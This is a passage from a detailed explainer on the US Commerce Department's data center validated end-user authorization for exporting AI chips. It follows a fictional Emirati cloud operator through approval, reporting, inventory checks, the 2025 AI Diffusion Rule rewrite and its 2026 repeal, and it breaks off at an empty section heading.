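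The regulation does not mention the assurance. It requires the committee to consider the country's export controls and its support for multilateral export control regimes, which are groups of governments that coordinate their restrictions. One such regime is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers arms and dual-use goods and has 42 members. No Gulf state belongs to it, but the regulation uses the phrase "support and adherence" and does not require membership. The committee could therefore give the Emirates credit for adopting similar controls in their own law, and had to decide how much credit to give.

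BIS did not publish a form for the assurance, say which official had to sign it, or set out what would happen if a government broke its promise, so Washington could negotiate different terms with each country. This flexibility may have been useful, since Emirati authorities control customs inspections and the entry of foreign officials, and Khor Cloud cannot make promises about either. It also made companies dependent on their governments. A state-backed operator in Abu Dhabi could presumably get a ministry to call Washington more easily than a small private competitor could, even one with better security.

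### The committee's decision

Khor Cloud's file then goes to the four departments on the End-User Review Committee. Commerce chairs the committee, and other agencies can take part where appropriate. Its procedures are in *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, which BIS wrote for the factory program in June 2007 and did not change for data centers.

The regulation lists what the committee should consider. Besides the assessment of the host country, the factors include:

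- the applicant's record of "exclusive engagement in appropriate end-use activities" and of compliance with US export controls;
- its ability to meet the terms of the authorization and to prevent both misuse and diversion of computing power;
- its technology control plan and its "technology roadmap", meaning its plans for future technology;
- its relationships with US and foreign companies;
- its agreement to on-site reviews, and whether officials should visit before approving it.

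BIS assigned no weights or passing scores to these factors and allowed the committee to consider others. A company that opened last year has almost no record to assess. The committee did not have to visit either site before approving Khor Cloud, although a visit to Fujairah might quickly show whether the landlord could enter the hall.

As in the factory program, approval requires a unanimous vote. If the Defense Department distrusts the Dubai customer, it can block Khor Cloud even if the other three departments are satisfied. More likely, it would use that power to negotiate a condition, such as a cap on what the customer may rent. The committee must also be unanimous to add new kinds of goods to an existing authorization.

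Removing a company or some of its eligible goods takes a majority vote, which means three votes if only the four regular members vote. No single department can block a removal, so removal is easier than approval in that respect. But a department that later loses confidence in Khor Cloud needs to persuade two others, and a two-to-two split leaves the authorization in place. The more cautious voting rule applies at approval, when the government knows least about how the data center will behave.

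The veto can also be overturned. A department that disagrees with the committee's decision can take the case to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, a more senior group that also settles disputes over licenses. Under the executive order that governs those disputes, this group decides by majority vote. A department that loses there can appeal to a board of cabinet secretaries and then to the President. So if Defense blocked Khor Cloud, Commerce could escalate the case and might win.

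The committee has 30 calendar days to decide, starting when all its member agencies have received the complete application. This deadline is weak because BIS set no time limit for the steps before the application circulates, and the clock stops while the committee waits for more information from the applicant. If the reviewers ask Khor Cloud about its 500 unexplained accelerators, the time it takes to answer does not count toward the 30 days. BIS did not say whether the clock also stops while the Emirati government's assurance is pending. An application is not approved automatically if the committee misses the deadline. Under the older program, five applications had waited for more than a year, so Khor Cloud would be unwise to plan its construction around the 30 days.

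### The approval letter and the effect of a refusal

If the committee approves Khor Cloud, BIS sends it a letter that lists the goods it may receive and any conditions. BIS said it would tailor the conditions to the national security and foreign policy risks of each case. Its examples of conditions included physical and digital security measures and a ban on access by people who work for organizations on the Entity List.

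BIS also adds the company to the public list in Supplement No. 7 to part 748. Each entry shows the type of authorization, the country, the company, the eligible goods by control number and the approved addresses. Every shipment has to match the entry (Crosby and López-Casero, 2024, *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization*). A supplier could therefore use the authorization to send H100 servers to Khor Cloud's building in Abu Dhabi, but not to a new building in Dubai until BIS had added that address.

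The public list doesn't show quantities or the conditions in the letter. If the committee wanted to cap the total at 5,000 accelerators, it had to make the cap a condition, which suppliers would not see on the list. Two suppliers could each send 4,000 accelerators without knowing about the other's sale. Preventing that would depend mainly on Khor Cloud, and on the reports and reviews that followed approval.

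If the committee refuses, BIS informs the company, but the procedures do not require BIS to give reasons. They also give Khor Cloud no way to appeal, because only government agencies can escalate a case. Its suppliers can still apply for ordinary licenses, but Commerce would handle those applications too, and its officials would now know about the Dubai firm and its shareholder in Shenzhen.

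## What an approved data center had to do

After approval, the data center's operator and its suppliers both had continuing duties. BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* set some duties for every approved site, and BIS could add others in the approval letter. Suppose the committee has approved both of Khor Cloud's sites, the building in Abu Dhabi and the leased hall in Fujairah, under the rule as it stood in October 2024. A supplier in Taiwan wants to send 1,400 H100 accelerators to Fujairah.

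### Before the chips ship

The supplier starts by checking that the Fujairah address and the accelerators' control number appear in Khor Cloud's entry on the public list. The list can lag behind the committee's decisions. According to the law firm Nixon Peabody, a company with an approval letter can receive goods before its name appears, and BIS had recently confirmed this in one case. But the text of the regulation permits shipments only to users on the list, so a careful supplier would want BIS's confirmation in writing.

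Before its first shipment, the supplier must also obtain a certification from Khor Cloud stating how Khor Cloud will use the goods and comply with the program. The certification repeats the promises in Khor Cloud's application, including its consent to visits by US officials. Each supplier needs its own certification, which also covers its later shipments, and must keep a copy for five years under the EAR's general recordkeeping rules.

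BIS did not ask suppliers to check whether the promises were true, although the EAR forbids a company to ship goods if it knows a violation is about to occur. The certification is mainly useful as evidence. If Khor Cloud later sells some of the accelerators, it can hardly claim it didn't know the rules, because its supplier has the certification on file.

The supplier must then give Khor Cloud a written notice that lists the goods and their control numbers and states that they are shipped under the authorization. Before the first shipment, the two companies agree in writing on when these notices will arrive. BIS let them choose one notice for each shipment or one for several, and a notice could arrive after the goods.

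The notice matters because Khor Cloud might already own H100s bought under an ordinary license with different conditions, and the two sets would look identical in the racks. BIS did not require serial numbers on the notice, so Khor Cloud would need its own system to track which conditions applied to which machine. Both companies had to keep the notices, but neither had to send them to BIS.

### Moving and using the chips

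Khor Cloud may use the accelerators only at its own facilities. It may move them from Fujairah to Abu Dhabi because both sites are on its list, but it needs separate permission to sell 50 of them to a university in Dubai or install them on a customer's premises. If it opens a data center in Riyadh, it needs a new authorization because each approval covers one country.

An approved data center could reexport goods only with BIS's specific permission. This could delay repairs, because sending a failed accelerator from Fujairah to a workshop in Taiwan is a reexport. BIS asked applicants to name any reexport destinations they planned to use, so Khor Cloud could have raised its repair arrangements when it applied. Otherwise it might have to wait for permission before sending broken equipment abroad for repair.

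These limits apply to the physical chips and do not restrict remote access. Khor Cloud also may not let anyone use the chips for the activities in part 744 of the EAR, which include work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on missiles. If a remote customer used the chips to design a missile, Khor Cloud would be in breach even if it had complied with the limits on the physical chips.

BIS did not limit data centers to civilian work. Under the factory program, companies in China could use their goods only for civil purposes, while companies in India could also use them for military ones. The data center provisions contain neither that restriction nor that explicit permission. Khor Cloud could apparently rent computing power to the Emirati defense ministry if the work fell outside part 744 and the approval letter did not forbid it.

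### The conditions in the letter

BIS could deal with remote use through the approval letter. In the Federal Register, it gave five examples of commitments that a letter might contain:

- to put physical and "logical" security in place, the latter meaning protections such as logins and software permissions;
- to deny access to individuals who work for entities or countries of concern;
- to deny access to anyone who works for, or on behalf of, an organization on the Entity List;
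- to ensure that US officials can inspect the site as necessary;
- to keep the computing power it provides to entities or countries of concern below "prohibited thresholds".

The access conditions depend on whom a person works for. As worded, they allow a Chinese citizen on Khor Cloud's staff to maintain the servers if she does not also work for a listed organization or another entity or country of concern. They bar an Emirati contractor who works on behalf of a listed company from doing the same job.

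The meaning of "access" is less clear. If it includes logging in from abroad, the second condition would prevent employees of an entity of concern from using the data center at all, and a cap on that entity's computing power would have little purpose. The conditions fit together better if "access" means entering the building or administering the machines, and the cap limits what customers can rent. BIS may also have intended to use different conditions for different companies. It did not define "access" in the rule, so it would have had to define it in each letter.

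The cap had a bigger gap, because BIS published no figure for the thresholds and didn't say whether it would measure chips in use at one time or total computing over a period. Suppose one customer rents 100 accelerators for 30 days and another rents 1,000 for three days. Both use 72,000 accelerator-hours. A cap of 500 accelerators at a time would stop only the second customer, while a monthly cap of 50,000 accelerator-hours would stop both. A letter could have specified a number and a unit, but applicants could not learn either from the rule. BIS first set a public threshold for Chinese companies' remote use in November 2026, in the separate control that Morrison Foerster describes.

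To meet the inspection condition, Khor Cloud can open its own building to American officials, but in Fujairah it would need a lease that requires the landlord to admit them.

### The half-yearly reports

An approved data center had to report to BIS twice a year. The report for January to June was due on 15 July, and the report for July to December was due on 15 January. Under the factory program, BIS required reports only from reexporters, and only once a year. The data center rule required them from both reexporters and the recipient, twice a year.

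Khor Cloud's report had to contain, "as appropriate":

- its current inventory of the goods it had received under the authorization;
- the dates on which goods arrived, and who received them;
- a description of how it was using its computing power;
- a list of its current customers, with a description of what each one used.

The word "current" creates a possible loophole. A customer might rent 1,000 accelerators in February, finish training a model in May and close its account, so it would no longer be a current customer on 30 June. BIS could argue that the customer belonged on the list because the report had to cover the whole period from 1 January, but Khor Cloud could leave it out under the literal wording. Because customers can start and stop using the service at will, a list of everyone who had used it since the last report would have been much more informative.

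The list also did not have to show who owned each customer. But in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), effective since 19 November 2026, BIS now expects data centers and chip exporters to investigate whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly.

The Taiwanese supplier had to file its own report, which named Khor Cloud and gave the destination, quantity, value and control numbers of the goods. In the preamble, BIS also called for a list of "intermediate consignees", such as a freight company that holds the goods on the way, but it left this out of the regulation itself. The omission is unfortunate because chips could disappear from a freight company's warehouse. Suppliers that shipped directly from the United States did not have to file a half-yearly report, but their shipments would normally leave a record with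 US customs.

BIS would learn of deliveries late. It might hear about an accelerator that arrived on 30 June 15 days later, but one that arrived on 1 July might not appear in a report until the following January, six and a half months later. If two suppliers together sent Khor Cloud more accelerators than it could use, BIS could discover the excess from the reports, but perhaps only after someone had resold it.

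### A stock count with 64 chips missing

An official could combine the two sets of reports to check whether any chips had gone missing. Suppose Khor Cloud had 2,000 accelerators on 1 January. Its suppliers report sending it another 3,000 by the end of June, which makes 5,000. Khor Cloud's July report gives an inventory of 4,912, so 88 are missing.

BIS did not require the report to list goods that had left a site, so the official has to ask Khor Cloud about them. Khor Cloud replies that it sent 24 failed accelerators to Taiwan for repair. BIS can confirm from its own files that it permitted the shipment. Khor Cloud also provides figures for each site, including the 80 accelerators it moved from Abu Dhabi to Fujairah.

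| H100 accelerators | Abu Dhabi | Fujairah | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| In stock on 1 January | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Sent by suppliers | +1,600 | +1,400 | +3,000 |
| Moved between the sites | −80 | +80 | 0 |
| Sent abroad for repair | −24 | 0 | −24 |
| Expected on 30 June | 3,496 | 1,480 | 4,976 |
| Khor Cloud's inventory | 3,496 | 1,416 | 4,912 |
| Unaccounted for | 0 | 64 | 64 |

The shortage is entirely in Fujairah. It consists of eight servers with eight accelerators each, or 1.3 percent of the expected stock. Their combined TPP is about a million.

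The official can use the record of arrivals to decide where to look next. If Khor Cloud logged all 1,400 accelerators into Fujairah, the loss happened after delivery, and the official should ask who had access to the hall. If it logged only 1,336, the other 64 never arrived or arrived after the end of June. The supplier's report doesn't have to include shipping dates, so the official would need the notice and the freight documents to tell whether the 64 were stolen or delayed.

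Clerical errors can also make accelerators appear to be missing. BIS defined the two reporting periods as 1 January to 30 June and 30 June to 31 December, so 30 June belongs to both. If a delivery arrived that day, Khor Cloud might count it in its mid-year stock and again among the deliveries for the second half. In January, the official would expect more accelerators than Khor Cloud had received.

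This method works best for detecting mistakes, thefts the operator doesn't know about, and losses in transit. It would not catch an operator that lies competently. If Khor Cloud's managers had sold the eight servers, they could have reported an inventory of 4,976, and the figures would have matched. Someone would have to do an on-site count in Fujairah to discover the sale.

### What BIS could check for itself

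BIS promised to review the records of suppliers and data centers "on a periodic basis", without setting an interval. Suppliers and data centers had to produce their records on request and allow on-site reviews of the certifications and the information in the reports. An inspector could, for example, ask to see the accelerators counted in a reported inventory. The inspector could also check matters outside the reports, such as the locks or the staff's passwords, because Khor Cloud's signed statement gave officials consent to check compliance with all the conditions of the authorization.

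The table sorts Khor Cloud's main duties by the evidence available for each.

| Duty | What BIS could verify itself | What rested on Khor Cloud's word |
|---|---|---|
| Account for deliveries | Quantities in suppliers' reports and US customs records | Arrival dates, and who took delivery |
| Keep the chips at approved sites | A physical count during a visit | The inventory between visits |
| Secure the buildings | Doors, guards and cameras during a visit | Whether staff follow the same rules afterwards |
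| Keep out people who work for listed organizations | Whether the employers it names are on the Entity List | Whether it has named everyone with access, and their real employers |
| Report its customers | The existence and, in some countries, the owners of the companies it names | Whether the list is complete, and who actually uses each account |
| Limit computing power for entities of concern | Very little without the company's data | Usage logs and bills |

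Officials could check the duties about hardware much more easily than the duties about how it was used. Inspectors could count the servers and compare the total with Khor Cloud's inventory, and the supplier would have no obvious reason to help hide a shortage. To check remote use, they would mostly compare Khor Cloud's own records with each other, such as its customer list with its billing system. They might still catch a careless operator, since falsifying several large systems consistently is hard. Intelligence agencies or a customer's own announcements could provide independent evidence, but BIS could not count on either.

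After approval, Khor Cloud still had to report material changes to the facts in its application, and it could not leave them for the next half-yearly report. BIS treated those facts as continuing statements, so a description of the security system that was accurate at approval could become false when the company changed contractors. BIS didn't define "material", and a new customer might or might not count as a material change. Khor Cloud could probably wait until the July report to disclose a local bank, but it surely had to disclose a subsidiary of a company on the Entity List before then.

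### Suspension and revocation

BIS could revise, suspend or revoke all or part of an authorization. For example, it could remove the Fujairah address after finding the shortage but keep the Abu Dhabi one, or stop deliveries of newer chips to both. Removal required only a majority vote of the committee. The regulation does not list grounds for removal or entitle the company to a warning or time to fix the problem. Officials could therefore act quickly when they suspected diversion, but an operator could also lose its status without having done anything wrong, as the Korean chipmakers later did.

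Revocation would stop further deliveries under the authorization. BIS did not say that a company had to return or switch off the chips it already had. Those chips would remain subject to the EAR, so Khor Cloud still could not sell them freely, but it could presumably keep using them. The threat of revocation would therefore be strongest while a data center was still receiving chips. It would be weaker once all 5,000 accelerators were running, until the company wanted newer ones.

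For an actual violation, US law also allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, and criminal prosecution if the violation was willful. A fine is hard to collect from a company with no assets in the United States. Putting that company on the Entity List would probably hurt it more, since it could then lose access to many other kinds of American goods.

### When the conditions ended

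The approvals had no fixed expiry date, but the conditions attached to an item ended automatically if the item no longer needed a license for the data center's location or became eligible for a license exception (a standing permission for shipments that meet certain criteria).

Suppose BIS had required Khor Cloud to limit what entities of concern could do with its H100s, and later stopped requiring a license to send H100s to the Emirates. The limit on the H100s would end, but any conditions on newer chips that still needed a license would continue. BIS wrote the clause for "item-specific" conditions, so it is unclear whether a general promise, such as guarding the building around the clock, would end when only some of the chips inside no longer needed a license.

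The clause is fair because once a nearby competitor can buy H100s without a license, there is little reason to hold Khor Cloud to special terms for having bought earlier. But BIS could relax a licensing requirement for reasons unrelated to remote use, such as a diplomatic agreement or the arrival of faster chips. Khor Cloud's Chinese customers could then use the older chips without the limit in its letter, even if the original concern about those customers remained.

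Some obligations would remain after the change. Khor Cloud would still have to follow the ordinary export rules to sell the H100s or send them abroad. If the chips had become eligible for a license exception, the terms of that exception would apply. The company would remain liable for earlier violations. BIS could still inspect the records of accelerators that had arrived under the authorization, so an official who noticed after the change that 64 were missing could look for them.

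## The January 2025 rewrite and its repeal

On 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, BIS replaced the Data Center VEU with two authorizations, the Universal VEU and the National VEU. Both were part of the AI Diffusion Rule, under which BIS planned to require a license for controlled AI chips sent anywhere in the world. Khor Cloud would have had about three and a half months to apply on the October 2024 terms before they were replaced.

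Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, describes three tiers of countries. A small group of close allies kept open access, China and other embargoed countries had none, and more than 120 countries in between faced limits on the computing power they could import. The new authorizations would therefore have mattered in many more places than the 2024 version.

### One approval for many countries, or one for each

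A company with Universal VEU status could build data centers in any country outside Macau and Group D:5 under a single approval. BIS reserved this status for companies based in the United States or one of 18 close allies, such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. A National VEU needed a separate approval for each country. Companies from almost anywhere outside Macau and Group D:5 could apply for National VEU status, according to the official notice *New BIS License Types C76* (2025).

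As an Emirati company, Khor Cloud would have been eligible only for National VEU status, which capped the total computing power a company could accumulate. The White House described the cap as the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years, far more than Khor Cloud's 5,000 accelerators.

The Emirates would also have needed a government-to-government arrangement with the United States. Unlike the assurance of 2024, this requirement was in the regulation. If either government had withdrawn from the arrangement, BIS could have revoked the status of the National VEUs in the Emirates and stopped Universal VEUs from operating there. A dispute between the two governments could therefore have hurt an American cloud company in the Emirates as well as Khor Cloud.

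The owner of the chips applied for the authorization. If it could not vouch for everything itself, it had to name the other companies that helped run the data center. This would have helped Khor Cloud, which could have named the landlord of its leased hall in Fujairah. The 2024 wording had left doubt about whether a leased hall qualified.

The rewrite also let a National VEU choose whether the public list showed its data center's address or only a corporate address. This made suppliers' work harder, because a supplier that saw only Khor Cloud's head office on the list could not tell from it whether Fujairah was an approved site.

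### Where a company could put its chips

BIS limited how much of its computing power a Universal VEU could place abroad. Suppose an American company owns one million identical AI chips.

| Location | Maximum share of the company's total | Maximum number of chips |
|---|---:|---:|
| Outside the United States | 50% | 500,000 |
| Outside the United States and the 18 allies | 25% | 250,000 |
| In any one country outside that group | 7% | 70,000 |

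If the company puts 250,000 chips in non-allied countries such as the Emirates, India and Brazil, it can put only another 250,000 in allied countries, because all the chips count toward the 500,000 limit. It would need at least four such non-allied countries to reach 250,000, since three could hold at most 210,000.

A Japanese company with the same million chips would face the second and third limits but not the first. It would have to keep at least 750,000 chips in the allied group, which includes the United States, but none would have to be in Japan.

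BIS measured the shares in TPP, so an older chip used up less of the allowance than a newer one. Seventy thousand H100s have about the same combined TPP as 221,000 A100s. The total covered chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. On a literal reading, it excluded chips the company rented.

Because the limits were percentages, a company could place more chips abroad if it installed more at home. To put another 7,000 chips in the Emirates, the American company would first have to bring its worldwide total to 1.1 million. It could also break a limit without shipping anything. If it retired 100,000 chips in Texas, its 7 percent limit would fall from 70,000 chips to 63,000, and it would have 7,000 too many in the Emirates. BIS said it would measure the 50 percent share on two reporting dates a year, but it set no dates for the 25 and 7 percent limits.

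The limits applied no matter how well a company guarded its sites. A data center in Abu Dhabi with perfect security used up as much of the 7 percent as a poorly guarded one. Unlike vetting, the limits were meant to keep most of the world's AI computing power in the United States and allied countries.

### Buildings and networks

In October 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a "cybersecurity plan" without naming a standard. Its *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* later listed 19 numbered guidelines that both Universal and National VEUs had to follow.

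The core requirement was security consistent with FedRAMP High. FedRAMP is the program through which the US government approves cloud services for its own agencies, and High is its strictest level, for data whose loss could do severe harm. The detailed measures come from the NIST 800-53 catalogue, and BIS added nine more from the same catalogue. An outside assessor had to confirm the data center's compliance every year. The assessor needed recognition from the FedRAMP office and must already have certified a cloud company at the High level.

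Some of the physical requirements were specific. Server rooms could have no windows, and each site needed either a 24-hour guard patrol or a perimeter alarm system with a 15-minute response time. Others were harder to apply. For example, the company needed procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips", but BIS did not explain how a private company could stop its host government from taking them.

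BIS also wanted to protect the weights of advanced AI models, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. A data center had to store the weights on machines that no other organization used, and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to those machines. If someone could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the company had to restrict that connection to a narrow interface, such as one that only accepts questions and returns answers. For a model with two terabytes of weights, that threshold is about 127 kilobytes a second, slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

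### Owners, suppliers and staff

Supplement No. 10 partly addressed the Wisconsin Project's old complaint about affiliates, because BIS applied the main ownership tests to the applicant and "all subsidiary and parent entities". The whole group could have no ties to military or military-intelligence end users, including joint research, and no foreign ownership, control or influence linked to Macau or a D:5 country. BIS took the criteria for foreign ownership, control or influence from the rules for American contractors that handle classified information.

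A company also had to report ownership stakes and debts held by organizations from those countries. Small stakes were exempt only if the company's shares traded mainly on an exchange in the allied group and the stake was below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower. For a company worth $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005 percent of the shares. Khor Cloud is private, so it would have had to report every such stake. But these tests still did not cover customers' owners, so the Shenzhen company's 30 percent stake in the Dubai software firm would not have counted.

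In January 2025, BIS narrowed the supply-chain rule from all Chinese-origin equipment to two categories that operators could check their purchases against. These were advanced chips and networking equipment from companies based in Macau or a D:5 country, and products that the Federal Communications Commission had already named as security risks.

BIS asked for more in other respects. A foreign VEU had to follow American restrictions on investing in Chinese technology as if it were an American company. It also needed a credible plan for respecting human rights, or a record of doing so, and had to keep American technology from supporting censorship or unlawful surveillance. An Emirati company with a state investor might reasonably have worried about how the committee would apply these human rights conditions.

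The staff rules covered a person's past employers as well as their present one. BIS said companies should not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for a government, army or intelligence service in Macau or a D:5 country, or for an organization on the Entity List. Someone who had worked for an ordinary Chinese company needed extra vetting. Lebanon was in Group D:5, so a Lebanese technician who had once worked for a ministry in Beirut would have needed an escort in Khor Cloud's server hall. Gulf employers recruit widely in the region, so the rule could have denied unescorted access to many people with no connection to China.

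### Transport and stock counts

The Bureau of Industry and Security also made the data center responsible for its chips in transit. The data center had to agree on a security plan with the supplier, use vetted shippers, keep a record of who held the chips at each stage, and count them on arrival. It had to report any theft, loss or tampering within 30 days.

That would have changed the case of the 64 accelerators missing from Fujairah. If they had disappeared on the way, Khor Cloud should have noticed at delivery and told BIS within a month, long before an official could compare the half-yearly reports.

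The new reports were due on 1 February and 1 August and had to account for chips at every facility in the corporate group, including chips that the company had lost, damaged, moved or resold. The report would have shown the official that Khor Cloud had moved 80 accelerators and that another 24 had failed, so the official could have investigated the other 64 immediately. A dishonest manager could still enter false numbers. The yearly outside assessment covered security controls, and BIS did not clearly require the assessor to count chips.

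The rewrite also seems to have contained a drafting error. The clause on installed chips left out facilities in Macau, in D:5 countries and in "countries not listed" among the allies. Taken literally, it would have required a company to list its chips in London and Tokyo but not in Abu Dhabi, where BIS had more reason to worry. A neighboring clause required companies to report total computing power for every country except Macau and the D:5 countries, so BIS could still have spotted a large discrepancy.

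### Limits on training

BIS did not want companies to train the most advanced models outside the allied group. A VEU needed BIS's permission to train a model there if it fell under control number 4E091, a new entry for the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It also needed permission to rent out computing power to a company based outside the group for training such a model.

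The restriction was aimed mainly at the largest sites and would hardly have mattered to Khor Cloud at first. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If training runs at 40 percent of that speed, 5,000 H100s need about 19 months to reach 10^26 operations. The 70,000 that an American company could place in the Emirates would need about six weeks.

Companies could still fine-tune an advanced model (train it further for a particular purpose) if this took no more than a quarter of the operations used in the original training. They could also rent out chips for inference, which is running a finished model. BIS said it would prohibit that abroad only if it put equivalent restrictions on data centers in the United States. Supplement No. 10 prohibited any support for Chinese military and intelligence organizations but contained no general ban on renting chips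 to civilian Chinese companies.

### The case for published standards, and the objections

With Supplement No. 10, Khor Cloud could have estimated its costs before applying. An architect could design a windowless hall with a perimeter alarm, but would get little guidance from a promise of adequate physical security. Publishing the standards also made it easier for outsiders to notice if the committee treated two similar companies differently. The yearly assessment would have given BIS evidence from someone other than the operator, although the operator would normally pay the assessor.

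A company could spend heavily to meet the published standards and still be refused. BIS still used phrases such as "credible plan", and it let reviewers consider "any other factor" that might give foreign interests influence over a company. BIS's codified committee procedures still required a unanimous vote as of August 2026.

The standards also may not have suited the risk. FedRAMP protects data in government clouds, so it is a sensible starting point for guarding model weights. It is less relevant to whether a manager secretly sells servers or rents them to a front company. Smaller operators would have had to pay to meet all the standards, whatever they used their chips for.

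Still, the loudest complaints concerned the wider rule. Morrison Foerster reports protests from industry and from American allies and partners. Gayed, a critic of the rule, argues that it restricted even American cloud companies' use of their own computing power abroad and drove allied governments to negotiate with hardware suppliers outside the United States. The 18 close allies did not include Poland, a NATO member, which helps explain why friendly governments also objected.

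Gayed's second objection is strongest for countries that had a realistic alternative to American chips, and weaker for a company that needed the fastest processors immediately. Either way, the objection is to caps and country tiers. BIS could have dropped both and kept the security requirements, or kept the caps without publishing any security standards. Because BIS combined them in one rule, the standards were lost in a dispute that was mostly about the caps and tiers.

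### Eighteen months without enforcement

The rule took effect in January 2025. Companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May 2025, or with the rest until 15 January 2026, according to *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. By 29 January 2025, the government's electronic filing system had codes for declaring shipments to Universal and National VEUs.

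On 13 May 2025, two days before the first deadline, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. It was fairly clear that companies could then ignore the rule's prohibitions without expecting a penalty, but much less clear what the announcement meant for the permissions the rule offered. Khor Cloud would still have needed the committee's approval to become a National VEU, even if BIS was not enforcing the requirements, and the committee would have had to apply standards from a rule that BIS planned to replace.

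The announcement also did not restore the October 2024 version. BIS had overwritten that text in January, and an agency can change the Code of Federal Regulations only by publishing an amendment. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear after May 2025 which parts of the rule remained valid, particularly the parts that wrote earlier BIS guidance into law.

The text stayed in the code for another year and a half. A copy of the regulations checked for updates on 26 August 2026 still contained all 19 guidelines in Supplement No. 10, including the 50, 25 and 7 percent limits. The eCFR, the government's online edition of the code, also still listed Supplements 7 to 10. Someone who read only the code could easily have believed that the program was operating.

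### The repeal of 19 November 2026

BIS formally rescinded the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion Rule, which it says were never enforced, in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 (91 FR 74970). The new rule also adds a license requirement for five more countries and a control on remote access. It is an interim final rule, which means that BIS put it into force before taking public comments. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, and BIS could still make changes.

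The Universal VEU cannot have survived in its 2025 form. Gayed reports that BIS deleted the list of close allies, which determined who could apply and how the location limits worked. He and Morrison Foerster report that BIS also removed control number 4E091, which the training limits depended on. Even if some sentences of Supplement No. 10 had stayed in the code by accident, nobody could apply them as written.

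It is less clear whether the October 2024 version came back, because repealing a rule does not automatically restore the text it replaced. That depends on the amending instructions, the numbered directions at the end of a rule that state which words to delete from the code and which to insert. BIS could have deleted every data center provision, restored the 2024 wording, or written something new.

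Gayed, who says he read all 30 pages of the rule, reports in an investment newsletter recommending Nvidia shares that BIS removed the Data Center VEU framework from section 748.15. He does not mention a replacement. He uses "Data Center VEU" for the 2025 program with its caps, so he may mean that no data center authorization remains, or only that the 2025 types are gone.

Other changes in the same rule do not resolve the doubt. Morrison Foerster writes that BIS restored the earlier license requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, but also that it removed "most of" the AI Diffusion Rule and kept, for example, a license exception for chip manufacturing. BIS evidently decided provision by provision, so its treatment of one provision is weak evidence about another.

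Since 19 November 2026, section 748.15 has most likely contained only the General VEU, with no separate authorization for data centers to apply for. This reading is provisional because it depends on Gayed's description. If it is right, Supplement No. 10 no longer has a purpose, but Supplements 7, 8 and 9 still do, since the General VEU also needs a public list, application requirements and a committee. Until BIS confirms otherwise, Khor Cloud and its suppliers should plan on ordinary licenses.

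If BIS restored the 2024 wording unchanged, the authorization now covers more countries than it originally did, because, as Crosby and López-Casero explained, its coverage depended on where controlled AI chips needed a license. It would again cover the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, along with the five newly controlled countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Any other country the Commerce Secretary designated under the new rule would also become eligible. France would remain ineligible. In the five added countries, the authorization would be most useful to operators based outside the United States, since US-based companies can already receive the chips there without a license if their suppliers file the required reports.

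## How many data centers were approved, and how chips were authorized instead

Khor Cloud is fictional, and no real data center appears to have progressed as far as it did. BIS's public list of validated end users included no data center at any point from October 2024 to 17 May 2026. During that time, the US government authorized large shipments of AI chips to the Gulf through individual licenses. In July 2026, it let ten named companies receive chips in the United Arab Emirates without a license.

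### The estimate of ten applications

When BIS created the Data Center VEU, it estimated that the rule would lead to ten applications. Federal agencies have to estimate how much time people will spend on the paperwork their rules require, and BIS put it at 29.4 minutes per submission, or just under five hours in total. That can only have covered the form itself, since writing a security plan, a customer list and a network description would take longer than half an hour.

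BIS did not say what period the ten applications covered or predict how many the committee would approve, so the number is a poor benchmark for the program. It does suggest that BIS would have considered a handful of approved operators normal.

### What the public list contained

Every approved site was supposed to appear on the public list in Supplement No. 7 to part 748 of the EAR, as BIS repeated in the Federal Register (2025). BIS can change the list only by publishing an amendment, so the amendment dates show when a data center could have been added.

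| Date | What happened to the list | Data centers listed |
|---|---|---:|
| 2 October 2024 | BIS reissued it with a new column for the type of authorization | 0 |
| 5 December 2024 | BIS removed Chinese companies, including the toolmaker Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment | 0 |
| 31 December 2025 | BIS removed the Chinese plants of Samsung and SK hynix and the Dalian plant | 0 |
| 17 May 2026 | No further amendment since December | 0 |

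BIS made the December 2024 amendment in a rule titled, in part, "Removals from the Validated End-User (VEU) Program", according to the Federal Register. Neither that rule nor the 2025 amendment added a data center in the Gulf.

By 17 May 2026, according to BIS's *Part 748*, five companies remained on the list: the Chinese businesses of AMD, Applied Materials, Boeing and Lam Research, and a General Electric company in India. BIS marked all five "General", and no entry includes the control numbers for AI chips, 3A090 and 4A090. So even AMD, which designs AI chips, could not use its listing to receive controlled chips in China.

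A data center could in principle have joined the list between 17 May and 19 November 2026, when BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, but this is unlikely. BIS had been saying for a year that it would not enforce the rule that contained the data center provisions, and that July it created a separate list in another part of the regulations to approve recipients in the Emirates.

### None listed, none approved, none applied

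The empty list is strong evidence that no data center received chips under the authorization, because the regulation allowed shipments only to listed users. It is slightly weaker evidence that the committee approved no data centers. BIS had apparently approved TSMC's Nanjing plant without publicizing it, and Nixon Peabody reported a case in which a company could receive goods before its name appeared on the list. But publication would not normally be delayed by a year and a half, and the committee's procedures treat a final decision to amend the list as clearance to publish it, so the committee most likely approved none.

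The number of applications is unknown. Under the EAR, BIS keeps information about license applications confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce or the under secretary who heads BIS approves its release. There is also no public record of failed requests for validated status, because officials have to notify only the applicant and the company concerned. The empty list would look the same if nobody had applied, if the committee had refused several companies, or if ten applications had been pending when BIS changed the terms in January 2025.

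The industry did not ignore the program. There is no public record of the committee refusing an application, so it would be wrong to say that the committee was too strict.

### Why no site was listed

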